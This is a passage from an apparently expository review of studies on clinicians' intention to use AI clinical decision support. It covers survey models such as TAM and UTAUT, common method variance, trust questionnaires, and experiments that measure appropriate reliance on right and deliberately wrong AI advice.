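*Predictors of Health Care Practitioners' Intention to Use AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Dingel, Kleine and colleagues, 2024) combined 17 studies with a total of 3,871 health care practitioners and medical students. The table gives the average correlation of each belief or trait with intention to use AI.

| Belief or trait | Samples | Correlation with intention | 95% interval |
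|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 10 | 0.73 | 0.63 to 0.82 |
| Performance expectancy (usefulness) | 16 | 0.66 | 0.59 to 0.73 |
| Social influence | 15 | 0.66 | 0.59 to 0.72 |
| Facilitating conditions | 6 | 0.66 | 0.42 to 0.90 |
| Attitude | 9 | 0.63 | 0.52 to 0.73 |
| Effort expectancy (ease of use) | 15 | 0.55 | 0.43 to 0.67 |
| Willingness to try new technology | 5 | 0.54 | 0.43 to 0.64 |
| Perceived risk | 10 | −0.21 | −0.35 to −0.08 |
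| Anxiety about AI | 3 | −0.41 | −0.98 to 0.15 |

The four UTAUT factors together explained 50 per cent of the variation in intention. Adding trust and perceived risk raised this to 60 per cent, mostly because of trust. In every model that included trust, it accounted for the largest share of the explained variation, between 29 and 35 per cent. Usefulness mattered more than ease of use, as in the older research.

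Effort expectancy had slightly negative coefficients (−0.06 and −0.11) in two of the models that included trust. Ease of use still has a clear positive correlation with intention, so these coefficients don't mean that clinicians prefer difficult tools. Clinicians who find a tool easy to use also tend to trust it and find it useful, and once the model accounts for those beliefs, ease of use adds little to the prediction of intention.

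The results behind these averages vary widely between studies. Dingel and colleagues estimate that the correlation between ease of use and intention would fall between 0.27 and 0.83 in 80 per cent of comparable settings. They tested whether age, gender, national culture and the type of decision support explained the differences, and found only two effects. Eleven of the 17 studies came from Asia and only one from the United States, and four did not specify the kind of AI. The less precise studies tended to raise five of the estimates, but not enough to change the conclusions.

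### Four surveys published in 2026

The newer surveys consistently find that usefulness matters, but their results on trust and social influence conflict. *How physicians embrace AI* (Cicin and Gürkan, 2026) surveyed 414 physicians in Türkiye with an online questionnaire in mid-2023. The study combines TAM with trust and the theory of planned behaviour. That theory adds perceived behavioural control, a person's sense of being able to carry out the behaviour, to the theory of reasoned action.

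Cicin and Gürkan compared the two theories by combining the beliefs in each into a single score. The coefficients for predicting intention were 0.599 for the theory of planned behaviour, 0.396 for TAM and 0.193 for trust. Cicin and Gürkan conclude that the theory of planned behaviour is the stronger predictor, but their results for the separate beliefs suggest another interpretation.

| Belief | Coefficient for intention | Theory |
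|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.537 | Planned behaviour |
| Perceived usefulness | 0.284 | TAM |
| Trust | 0.141 | Added |
| Perceived ease of use | 0.058 (not significant) | TAM |
| Perceived behavioural control | −0.033 (not significant) | Planned behaviour |
| Subjective norm | −0.045 (not significant) | Planned behaviour |

Attitude accounts for nearly all of the advantage over TAM, but the 1989 version of TAM also included attitude. If the researchers had included it in TAM, TAM would have had the advantage. Attitude may also be hard to separate from intention in this survey. One check estimates how strongly two scales would correlate without random error, and values above 0.85 suggest that both may measure the same thing. The value for attitude and intention was 0.858, although the paper reports that all values were below 0.85.

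Trust had a correlation of 0.478 with intention, but added little to the prediction from the other five beliefs. The published coefficients and correlations imply that all six beliefs together explained about 69 per cent of the variation in intention, compared with about 68 per cent without trust. Physicians who trusted AI tended to like it and find it useful, and those ratings already predicted their intentions.

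*Attitudes, perceptions, and factors influencing the adoption of artificial intelligence* (Alrashed and Alsaheil, 2026) surveyed 521 health care staff, including 89 administrators, in Saudi Arabia in March 2026. It used UTAUT without a trust variable and analysed the answers with ordinary regression. Intention to use AI was 0.491 points higher for each extra point of performance expectancy on the five-point scale. The coefficient was 0.224 for effort expectancy and close to zero for social influence and perceived risk. The paper reports no R², so it is unclear how much of the variation in intention these beliefs explained.

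Among the 75 nurses, those who felt more social pressure to use AI had lower intentions of using it (a coefficient of −0.303). Alrashed and Alsaheil suggest that nurses may see such pressure as an order instead of an invitation. In the meta-analysis, by contrast, social influence had a coefficient of 0.27 even with the other UTAUT factors in the model. The nurse finding needs repeating in a larger sample before a hospital acts on it. Administrators had the highest intentions, although many would never use a diagnostic tool themselves. Excluding them lowers the average intention score from 4.04 to about 3.96 out of 5.

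In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Orthopedic Practice* (2026), Baciu, Măciuceanu Zărnescu and colleagues surveyed 166 orthopaedic doctors in Romania. In their model, five beliefs influence attitude towards AI, and only attitude influences intention to use it. Usefulness had the largest coefficient for attitude, at 0.27, followed by digital skills (0.22), perceived advantages (0.21), ease of use (0.18) and trust (0.18). The coefficient from attitude to intention was 0.65.

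These five beliefs explained 83 per cent of the variation in attitude, and attitude explained 43 per cent of the variation in intention. The first figure is unusually high. Based on the correlations in the paper, an ordinary linear model would explain only about two-thirds of the variation in attitude, so the difference probably comes from the curved relationships that the software can fit. The survey also measured attitude and intention with one question each, which is less reliable than averaging several.

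The fourth survey is *Acceptance and Readiness for AI Among United Arab Emirates–Based Health Care Practitioners* (Alsalloum, Badr and colleagues, 2026), with 182 respondents. Trust had a direct coefficient of 0.452 for acceptance, about the same as respondents' general view of AI's effect on their profession (0.459). The coefficients for perceived benefit and perceived risk were 0.168 and −0.140. The acceptance scale combined seven items on usefulness, ease of use, social influence, enjoyment and intention into one score, so the survey cannot test whether usefulness leads to intention.

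### Questions about AI in general

None of the four surveys asked clinicians to rate a named tool.

| Survey | When | What respondents rated | Experience of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicin and Gürkan | June to September 2023 | "AI technologies", with no definition | 29% said their institution used AI |
| Alsalloum and colleagues | April to December 2024 | AI in general, with a definition | 25% had experience or training |
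| Alrashed and Alsaheil | March 2026 | "Medical AI" in general | 51% had used it at least once |
| Baciu and colleagues | 2026 | AI in orthopaedic practice | 40% used it at least occasionally |

When clinicians are asked about AI in general, each has to imagine what the term refers to. One orthopaedic doctor may think of software that finds fractures on X-rays, another of a surgical robot and a third of an AI scribe. When Baciu and colleagues asked where doctors used or would mainly use AI, 33 per cent chose image analysis and only 7 per cent chose administration and documentation. A high average intention to use AI in that survey is therefore weak evidence that the same doctors would welcome a scribe. Fishbein and Ajzen's rule that a question should match the specific behaviour supports this conclusion.

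Some respondents knew very little about what they were rating. In the Saudi survey, 57 of the 521 had not heard of medical AI. In the Emirates, 74 of the 182 believed that AI outputs are free of bias, and only 31 knew that this is false. Some of the trust that clinicians report in such surveys may rest on misconceptions, and could fall once they see a tool make mistakes. The Turkish physicians answered more than three years ago, so they were judging much weaker AI than hospitals can buy now.

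General questions about AI still have some use. A health ministry planning training for thousands of staff may want to know how they feel about AI before anyone has chosen a product. Trust is also associated with acceptance when questions concern a specific tool. Baciu and colleagues cite a study by Stevens and Stetson in which trust explained 56 per cent of the variation in clinicians' acceptance of one AI application.

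### Who answers

All four research teams recruited through professional contacts, social media or both. Baciu and colleagues used snowball sampling, sending their questionnaire to doctors they knew and asking them to pass it on. Three of the teams state that they could not calculate a response rate because nobody knew how many people had received the invitation, and the Turkish paper does not report one.

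Enthusiasts are probably more likely to answer an online survey about AI, which can change the results considerably. In the Saudi survey, 71.6 per cent of respondents intended to use AI. If people who intended to use it were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, the true figure would be about 56 per cent. Alrashed and Alsaheil acknowledge that digitally engaged staff were probably overrepresented.

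The effect on correlations is harder to predict. If nearly everyone who responds likes AI, their answers differ little, and links between beliefs may look weaker than they are among all clinicians. A mixture of enthusiasts and determined opponents, with few people in between, would make those links look stronger. Recruiting more clinicians in the same way doesn't correct either problem.

### Where trust belongs in the model

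The three surveys that measured trust place it at different points in their models. In the Emirati model, trust comes first and affects perceived benefit, perceived risk and acceptance. In the Turkish model, trust is a mediator, so usefulness and ease of use affect intention partly through trust. In the Romanian model, trust is one of five causes of attitude and has no direct link to intention.

These choices strongly affect how important trust appears to be. Its total effect in a model is its direct coefficient plus the product of the coefficients along each indirect route. For the Emirati model this gives:

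0.452 + (0.704 × 0.459) + (0.191 × 0.168) + (−0.301 × −0.140) = 0.85

The corresponding total in the Turkish model is only 0.141, because trust has no indirect paths to intention. The outcomes also differ (one is a broad acceptance scale, the other is intention), but much of the gap comes from how the models arrange the paths between variables. In the Emirati model, the total for trust includes effects that pass through perceptions of AI, while in the Turkish model, part of the effect of trust is counted under usefulness and ease of use.

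Answers collected at one time cannot settle which arrangement is right. Suppose usefulness and trust have a correlation of 0.6, and trust and intention have one of 0.5. Three different accounts fit these numbers:

| Model | What would happen with an AI scribe |
|---|---|
| Usefulness → trust → intention | Doctors find it useful, so they come to trust it and plan to use it |
| Usefulness ← trust → intention | Doctors trust it, so they judge it useful and also plan to use it |
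| Intention → trust → usefulness | Doctors have decided to use it, so they persuade themselves that it is trustworthy and useful |

All three models predict the same correlation between usefulness and intention, 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. A survey that found exactly 0.30 would fit them equally well, so no measure of fit could identify the correct one. The difference matters in practice because a campaign to build trust would raise intention under the first two models but not under the third.

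The Romanian model allows trust to affect intention only through attitude. Trust correlated with attitude at 0.525, and attitude with intention at 0.610, so under this model trust and intention should correlate at about 0.32. The actual correlation was 0.587. Trust was evidently linked to intention in some way that the model leaves out, and trust's coefficient of 0.18 for attitude understates that link.

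The wording of the items may partly explain this. One of the Romanian trust items was about whether doctors would consider information from an AI system when making clinical decisions, which is close to asking whether they intend to use it. Dingel and colleagues quote a trust item from another study about whether AI could provide a "completely accurate diagnosis assistant service". Someone who agrees with that statement would almost have to find the tool useful. Trust can also mean willingness to depend on a system despite possible harm, and scales designed specifically to measure trust separate this more carefully from belief in the system's accuracy.

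Cicin and Gürkan also overstate the role of trust as a mediator. In their abstract, they describe trust as fully mediating the effects of several beliefs, including usefulness. Full mediation would leave usefulness with no direct effect, but its direct coefficient was 0.284, about twelve times its indirect effect through trust (0.024). For TAM as a whole, they report an indirect effect of −0.036, although the two positive coefficients used to calculate it multiply to +0.036. Neither value is statistically significant.

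To find out whether trust changes doctors' intention to use an AI scribe, researchers would have to change trust. They could show a randomly chosen half of a group of doctors an accurate record of the scribe's errors, then compare the two halves' intentions. Measuring trust several months before intention would help establish which came first, but would not rule out a third factor, such as general enthusiasm for technology, that influences both.

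### Common method variance

Common method variance makes these correlations still harder to interpret. When the same person answers every question on the same form, a good mood, a habit of agreeing or a wish to appear consistent can affect all the answers. Suppose 60 per cent of the variation in each score comes from the belief it is meant to measure, 20 per cent from such shared influences and 20 per cent from random noise. If the shared influences affect both scores in the same direction, then:

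observed correlation = 0.6 × true correlation + 0.2

Two unrelated beliefs would have an observed correlation of 0.20, and a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as 0.38. Random noise, by contrast, weakens correlations. In this example, the two effects cancel at a true correlation of 0.50, and correlations above that look weaker than they are.

Many researchers then correct for noise by dividing the observed correlation by a measure of the scales' reliability. Dingel and colleagues did so for the values in their table, which raised the correlation for trust from 0.66 to 0.73. But coefficient alpha measures only consistency, so it counts the shared influences as reliable measurement. In the example, reliability would be 0.80 (the 60 and 20 per cent together), and dividing by it produces these results:

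| True correlation | Observed | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.78 |

If the same proportions applied to the meta-analysis, the corrected figure of 0.73 for trust would correspond to a true correlation of 0.64, and the figure of 0.55 for ease of use would correspond to 0.40. Nobody has measured the real proportions in these surveys, so the calculation is only an illustration. It suggests that the link between trust and intention is probably real but its exact size is uncertain.

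Perceived risk could be affected differently, because respondents who tend to agree with survey statements would score higher on both risk and intention. This would hide part of a negative correlation, so risk may matter more to clinicians than the pooled value of −0.21 or the near-zero Saudi coefficient suggests. But if a general liking for AI influences both scores, respondents would rate its risks lower and their intentions higher, and the negative correlation would look too strong.

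In *Estimating the Effect of Common Method Variance* (2009), Rajeev Sharma, Philip Yetton and Jeff Crawford compared TAM studies that had measured use in different ways. Usefulness correlated much more strongly with use when people rated their own use on scales similar to those for usefulness than when computers recorded it. The researchers concluded that common method variance was a substantial problem in TAM research. This comparison is not possible in surveys of intention, because only the respondents can report what they intend.

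### Why the usual checks miss it

The best-known statistical check for common method variance is Harman's test. Researchers put all the items into one factor analysis and see how much of the variation the first factor accounts for. If that factor accounts for less than half, they usually conclude that common method variance is not a serious problem. Alsalloum and colleagues found 36.49 per cent for their 30 items and concluded that a single shared factor was unlikely to mainly explain their results.

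The weakness of the test is that a shared influence can distort every correlation without accounting for half of the variation. Imagine a survey with 30 items, five for each of six completely unrelated beliefs, in which every item has the same 60, 20 and 20 per cent make-up as before. Items for the same belief would have a correlation of 0.8, and items for different beliefs one of 0.2. The share of the first factor would be:

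(1 + 4 × 0.8 + 25 × 0.2) / 30 = 9.2 / 30 = 31 per cent

This imaginary survey would pass the test easily, although every link it shows between beliefs is false. With the noise still at 20 per cent, the shared influence would have to make up more than 43 per cent of each item's variation before the survey failed. The Emirati result of 36.49 per cent therefore rules out only an extreme problem. It does not show that a milder one exists, because genuine links between beliefs also increase the first factor's share.

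The Turkish and Romanian teams used a different check, the variance inflation factor, which measures how well the other scores in a model predict each one. A common limit is 3.3, which a score reaches when the others predict 70 per cent of its variation. In the imaginary survey the value would be about 1.2. Cicin and Gürkan adopted the limit of 3.3 but reported that all their values were below 5, a more lenient limit. Baciu and colleagues' values stayed below 3.3, but they still warn that the shared method may have contributed to the 83 per cent of variation explained.

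Better study design is more effective than a test applied afterwards. Researchers can measure beliefs and intention on different days, so that a passing mood affects only one of them. They can also word some statements positively and others negatively, or take one measurement from another source, such as system logs.

### Criticism of TAM and the case for it

Critics have also questioned the theory itself. Ammenwerth, drawing partly on Holden and Karsh, argues that clinical systems differ too much from the voluntary office software for which Davis designed TAM. The success of clinical systems also depends on training, technical support and how well they fit the whole team's work. Many researchers have therefore added variables to TAM, such as trust or anxiety about computers. Ammenwerth concludes that neither TAM nor UTAUT has consistently predicted acceptance and use in health care.

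Richard Bagozzi co-wrote the 1989 paper that added intention to TAM, but later became a critic of the model. In *The Legacy of the Technology Acceptance Model and a Proposal for a Paradigm Shift* (2007), he argued that it is too simple and barely accounts for emotions, group decisions or the goals people hope to achieve by using a system. It also treats intention as leading straight to use, whereas people often have to plan, overcome obstacles and control their own habits. A doctor may intend to use an AI scribe but give up after three clinics in which the recording fails.

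Izak Benbasat and Henri Barki made a more practical criticism in *Quo Vadis, TAM?* (2007). Many studies had confirmed that people want to use systems they find useful, but few had investigated what makes a system useful. The surveys of clinicians have the same limitation. From the Saudi result that usefulness matters most, the developer of a sepsis alert can't tell whether to reduce false alarms, give earlier warnings or explain each prediction.

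The main defence of TAM is that it is simple and predicts intention well. *Understanding Psychosocial Barriers to Healthcare Technology Adoption*, a review of 20 studies, says TAM is popular because it reduces acceptance to two ideas that researchers and participants can easily grasp. A busy nurse can answer a twelve-item questionnaire in a few minutes. Studies across different countries, professions and technologies have also repeatedly found a link between usefulness and intention, and such consistency is unusual for a theory of behaviour at work.

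This consistency is good evidence that clinicians who expect no benefit from a tool rarely say they will use it. The high percentages of explained variation are less impressive, because some of the items are so similar. Someone who agrees that AI would be useful in their job, and that using it is a good idea, has already nearly answered the question about intention. Adding trust, risk and anxiety may improve the prediction, but it makes the questionnaire longer and the results harder to compare with earlier studies. A hospital considering a particular AI scribe would learn more by asking about specific benefits, such as whether doctors expect to finish their notes before going home.

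## Studies that compare stated trust with use of AI advice

Neither the SUS nor the original TAM questionnaire measures trust. Item 9 of the SUS, on confidence in using the system, comes closest, but neither questionnaire has an item on whether the output is correct. A doctor could give an AI scribe the best possible answer on all 22 items and still distrust it enough to reread every draft.

Some indirect evidence suggests that confidence with technology is separate from trust in AI. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists how well they cope with technology in general. Their answers did not predict how much they trusted an AI tool for skin lesions or how far they followed its advice. Confidence in using a particular tool, which item 9 of the System Usability Scale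 measures, might be a better predictor.

### Questionnaires designed to measure trust

Jian and colleagues wrote the most widely used trust questionnaire, which has 12 items about automated systems in general. It goes by several names, including the Trust in Automation Scale and the Trust in Automated Systems Survey. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) reports that Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale because they found strong negative correlations between ratings of the two. Later analyses found two related groups of items, one for trust and one for distrust. The distinction may be real, since a nurse can find a sepsis alert helpful and still worry about what it misses. But the SUS items also split into favourable and unfavourable groups, so the wording of the trust items could be partly responsible for their split.

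In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) tested this questionnaire in two studies covering a range of AI applications and found it valid and reliable, but often too long when people must answer it repeatedly. In *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) object that it tends to produce overly positive answers and is worded too generally. People who have just received health advice may not know how to answer an item on whether the system behaves in an "underhanded manner".

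Kopka and colleagues also argue that most such scales measure perceived trustworthiness, meaning beliefs about a system's qualities, rather than trust itself. Their TAIGHA scale has ten items about a single piece of AI health advice. To test it, they gave 385 people in the United Kingdom a description of a patient's symptoms and asked them to choose between emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care. The participants then saw AI advice and chose again. Among those whose first choice differed from the advice, switching was more closely related to TAIGHA scores than to scores on general trust scales.

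That is better evidence than a correlation with intention, but participants rated their trust after making the second choice, so some may have adjusted the rating to justify that choice. They were also members of the public, who have less medical knowledge than clinicians and so are less able to check the advice.

TrAAIT is a 20-item questionnaire for clinicians who already use a particular AI application, and it takes about five minutes. Stevens and Stetson developed it at a cancer centre with 93 clinicians who used an AI communication tool, and validated it with 73 who used speech-to-text software to write notes in the EHR. In their model, trust depends on how credible the information is, how reliable the application is and how much value the clinician sees in it. Trust was strongly linked to acceptance, which they measured as willingness to adopt the tool, not as use recorded in system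 logs. Perceived value is close to TAM's perceived usefulness, so this link may partly reflect people's tendency to accept tools they consider useful.

Two other scales focus on explanations. *Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (2019) introduces the System Causability Scale, whose ten items are modeled on the SUS. One item covers whether the user needed more references, such as medical guidelines, and would have picked up the most common complaint about the brain-injury software, its lack of supporting evidence. The scale does not cover whether the advice was right, and a clear explanation can accompany a wrong answer.

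The System Explainability Scale combines understandability, trust and usability in one score, according to the University of North Carolina, so it could hide differences between them. In *Usability Testing of an Explainable AI-enhanced Tool for Clinical Decision Support* (Kibria, Kucirka and Mostafa, 2025), 20 clinicians tried a tool that estimates the risk of depression after childbirth. All 20 completed every task, and the median time to enter the first patient was 50 seconds, but some had doubts about accuracy, privacy and bias. One feared that an inexperienced clinician would take the middle colour band to mean that a patient was fine, when the cut-off might be arbitrary.

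Many researchers write or adapt their own items instead. *The Mediation of AI Trust on AI Uncertainties and AI Competence* reports a survey of nurses in which one of eight trust items was "I would rely on AI without hesitation". In *Clinical experience and perception of risk affect the acceptance and trust*, Schulz, Kee and colleagues (2025) asked gastroenterologists to imagine a colleague describing an AI application, and to say whether they would fully believe the colleague or have doubts. A low rating on that item could reflect distrust of the AI or of the colleague.

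Validated scales may not work the same way with new groups of people. In *On a Scale of 1 to 5*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues gave the 12-item Human-Computer Trust Scale to 122 people in the United States and found that the items fell into three groups instead of the original four. Two studies that report "trust" may therefore have measured different things.

### Appropriate reliance

Higher trust is desirable only if the system is capable enough to justify it. McGrath and colleagues point out that trusting a system beyond its capability can make people complacent. On the nurses' questionnaire, a nurse who always examines the patient before acting on a sepsis alert would lose points for hesitating, although a careful hospital would want nurses to do that examination.

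Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| AI is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

Suppose nurses on two wards each receive 100 sepsis alerts, 80 correct and 20 false. Nurses on both wards rate their trust in the alerts at 5 out of 7.

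| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust | 5 out of 7 | 5 out of 7 |
| Right alerts followed | 64 of 80 (80%) | 78 of 80 (97.5%) |
| False alerts followed | 16 of 20 (80%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| All alerts followed | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Appropriate decisions | 64 + 4 = 68 | 78 + 18 = 96 |

Only the nurses on ward B can tell right alerts from false ones. Neither the trust ratings nor the overall share of alerts followed reveals this, because both are the same on the two wards. A simple measure that does is:

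discrimination = share of right advice followed − share of wrong advice followed

Discrimination is 0 percentage points on ward A and 87.5 on ward B. Nurses who followed every alert or ignored every alert would also score 0.

Ignoring a correct sepsis alert could lead to a patient's death, while following a false one may lead only to an unnecessary blood test. Nurses who follow alerts they doubt may therefore be making a sensible choice, even though some of those decisions count as over-reliance in the table. Clinicians have less reason to accept a dose they doubt in an AI scribe's note, since checking it takes seconds and signing a wrong one could be dangerous.

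### Usability scores alongside recorded decisions

Clinicians can adopt some of an AI tool's advice much more than the rest, even though the tool has a single SUS score. In *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave ten practitioners five published cases, each with a full diagnosis and treatment plan from the language model DeepSeek-R1. The practitioners could adopt, modify or reject each part of a plan. They gave the system an average SUS score of 76.8 (SD 5.9).

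Across 400 decisions, the practitioners adopted 74 per cent of the recommendations unchanged, modified 24 per cent and rejected 2 per cent. The share adopted unchanged was 98 per cent for Western diagnosis, 88 per cent for treatment methods and 80 per cent for identifying the pattern of illness that traditional medicine treats. For medication it was only 32 per cent, and they modified another 62 per cent. The SUS score of 76.8 applies to the whole system, so it could not have shown which parts of a plan practitioners would change.

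Other ratings in the study were closer to these decisions. On a five-point scale, the practitioners rated usability at 4.50 but the system's accuracy in linking traditional and Western diagnoses at only 3.10. Even the accuracy rating would not have fully predicted the pattern, since they accepted nearly all the Western diagnoses.

It is also unclear whether the changes to medication were improvements. Two experts gave the prescriptions and medication an average score of 3.45 when the AI worked alone, 3.51 after practitioners revised its plans, and 2.75 when practitioners worked without it. The revisions may have been mostly matters of preference, or good and bad changes may have offset each other. Liu and colleagues did not deliberately include any wrong advice, so the adoption rates cannot be divided into appropriate reliance and over-reliance.

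A second study measured both usability and trust, but with only two raters. *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues, 2026) examined whether AI could help doctors advise Turkish courts on placing adults under guardianship. The raters, both specialists in forensic medicine, assessed 60 written cases without AI, then again with a model's recommendation and reasons. They gave the AI an average SUS score of 72.4 and rated their trust at 5.0 out of 7.

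The specialists revised their initial recommendation in 13.3 per cent of reviews without AI and 6.7 per cent with it. If these percentages refer to the 60 cases, they correspond to 8 and 4 revisions. The specialists always worked without AI first, so they may have made fewer revisions with AI because they had already seen the cases. Aydogan and colleagues shuffled the cases between sessions to reduce this effect, but they acknowledge that it could remain and call the results exploratory.

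A specialist who immediately accepts a wrong recommendation has nothing to revise, so fewer revisions are not necessarily better. The models' accuracy was uneven. In the full set of 234 cases, the best model agreed with the medical board 86 per cent of the time. For a milder form of guardianship, which legally depends on the person's own request, accuracy was only about 30 per cent, and the models often recommended full guardianship instead. The case descriptions did not state whether the person had made such a request, which may explain some of these errors. The average trust rating of 5.0 does not show whether the specialists trusted the models less on these cases, and the study does not report how often they followed a wrong recommendation.

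### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

Researchers can measure over-reliance directly by including deliberate errors in the AI's advice. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, showed 59 nurses and 9 physicians 21 invented patient cases. Each case came with an AI diagnosis and recommendation, which were right in 10 cases and deliberately wrong in 11. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated how much they trusted it, how transparent it was and how likely they were to act on it. After each case, they learned whether the recommendation had been right and gained or lost ten points.

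| | Accepted | Not accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations (680) | 568 (84%) | 112 (16%) |
| Wrong recommendations (748) | 374 (50%) | 374 (50%) |

Discrimination was therefore about 34 percentage points, so the participants could partly tell right advice from wrong. After adjustment for other factors, their average trust was 0.77 points lower on the seven-point scale when the recommendation was wrong. But they still accepted half of the wrong recommendations. A hospital that saw only the difference in trust might have expected its staff to reject far more of them.

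Choudhury and colleagues compared average trust with average acceptance, but did not test whether a participant's trust in a recommendation predicted the decision about it. The experiment therefore does not show whether individual participants accepted advice that they distrusted. Such a test would also have been flawed, because one of the three trust items was about how likely participants were to act on the recommendation, and they answered it on the same screen as the decision.

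The study does provide some evidence about intention, the main outcome in TAM. Before starting, participants rated on a five-point scale whether they would like to use AI in their practice. Each extra point was associated with 0.39 points more trust in the recommendations. There was no clear sign that participants with higher intentions distinguished more sharply between right and wrong advice. A stronger intention to use AI may therefore go with more trust in both its correct and incorrect recommendations.

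The results may not apply to a real hospital tool. The AI was wrong more than half the time, and many nurses do not routinely make diagnoses. The participants came from a paid online panel, and nobody checked their professional credentials. Half of them had only 45 seconds per case. The researchers counted 50 missing decisions as rejections, but the results change little without them, with participants accepting 52 per cent of wrong recommendations and rejecting 13 per cent of right ones.

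Küper and colleagues tested directly whether stated trust predicts reliance. Their 223 dermatologists saw 24 images of skin lesions and placed each on a scale from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). They then saw the AI's rating and could change their own. The researchers told them that the AI was about 80 per cent accurate, made it wrong on five images, and randomised the order of right and wrong advice. They measured reliance as the weight of advice:

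weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (AI's answer − first answer)

A dermatologist who changed a rating from 40 to 50 after seeing an AI rating of 80 would have moved 10 of the 40 points toward the AI's rating, a weight of 0.25. The actual average was about 0.1, so most dermatologists moved little.

Stated trust explained 5.8 per cent of the variation in this weight, a correlation of about 0.24. In the 2024 meta-analysis, trust explained 53 per cent of the variation in intention, a correlation of 0.73. The two figures come from different people and methods, but they suggest that trust scores are much more closely related to what clinicians say they will do than to what they do. The trust questionnaire was reliable (an alpha of 0.9), so random error in its scores is unlikely to account for much of the gap.

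Dermatologists who trusted the AI more were more likely to correct a wrong first answer when the AI was right, but also more likely to abandon a correct one when the AI was wrong. Trust explained about 6 per cent of the variation in the first tendency and 4 per cent in the second. The paper reports 24.1 and 21 per cent, but its test statistics do not support those figures, which appear to be the correlations before squaring.

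The cases in which the dermatologist and the AI initially differed show how little the advice helped:

| First answer | AI advice | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1,384 | Dermatologist corrected 139 (10.0%) |
| Right | Wrong | 569 | Dermatologist abandoned 82 correct answers (14.4%) |

By this measure, wrong advice was slightly more persuasive than right advice. Part of the difference could come from the scoring, because a small move across a cut-off counted as a changed answer. By weight of advice, however, the dermatologists moved slightly further towards right advice. Their accuracy rose only from 64 to 65 per cent, although the AI was right on 79 per cent of the images. Under-reliance was the larger problem here, whereas Choudhury and colleagues found more over-reliance. The dermatologists mostly kept their own answers, perhaps because they were specialists judging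 familiar images.

Neither team gave participants the SUS or the TAM questionnaire, so these experiments cannot show directly whether usability or usefulness scores predict reliance. Researchers could easily add the questionnaires to such an experiment.

Other experiments confirm that wrong advice can make clinicians much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20 per cent when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

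In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback reduced accuracy by 9.6 per cent among radiography students and 4.3 per cent among qualified radiographers. The radiographers trusted AI less and had more experience. Their experience alone could explain the difference, so the result does not show that lower trust protected them.

Confidence, like stated trust, can be a poor guide to how well clinicians use AI advice. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* describes an experiment in which clinicians made 62.5 per cent of diagnoses correctly when an AI tool suggested the right answer and 40.0 per cent when it suggested a wrong one. They tended to be more confident with the tool than without it, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Their confidence did not vary with whether the tool was right. If the mere presence of an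 AI tool makes clinicians more confident, they could give favourable answers about confidence even when they have made a serious mistake.

### What shapes stated trust

Clinicians' trust depends on much more than how easy a tool is to use. Tun, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers*, reviewed 27 studies and identified eight themes:

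- transparency
- training and familiarity
- usability
- clinical reliability
- credibility and validation in different settings
- ethics, including legal liability
- design centred on people
- customisation and control

Usability is therefore one possible cause of trust, so SUS and trust scores may correlate somewhat. But a tool can be usable and still lack validation, or leave a doctor unsure who would be liable for its errors. Sixteen of the 27 studies were qualitative, so the review is more informative about which themes clinicians raise in interviews than about how much each one matters. Most of the research also examines what makes clinicians trust AI rather than whether they trust it in the right cases.

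*Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* summarises research finding that clear, clinically relevant explanations can increase trust and confusing ones can reduce it. But a persuasive explanation of a wrong recommendation would raise a trust score while making the clinician's decision worse.

Errors can also reduce trust too far. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes cases in which clinicians' trust fell sharply after they saw an AI make a mistake, even though its overall performance was within the expected range. A clinician who rates an AI scribe the day after finding an invented symptom may give a much lower trust score than one who rates it after a week of good notes, even if their scribes are equally accurate.

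Schulz and colleagues surveyed 319 gastroenterologists in the Asia-Pacific region about AI that finds, classifies or helps to remove growths in the bowel. Doctors with more experience expected less risk from AI and were somewhat more willing to accept it. Among these experienced doctors, those who saw little risk were the most accepting, but among less experienced doctors, those who saw more risk were more accepting.

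That reversal is hard to explain. Inexperienced doctors who take the risks seriously might also be more aware of their own need for help, but Schulz and colleagues did not test this. The effect was also small. The combination of experience and risk accounted for about 2.5 per cent of the variation left over by the other factors, compared with 28.5 per cent for general attitude towards AI. The survey measured willingness to accept and try AI in imagined situations, so its results can't show which doctors would notice when the AI was wrong.

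### Reasons to ask about trust anyway

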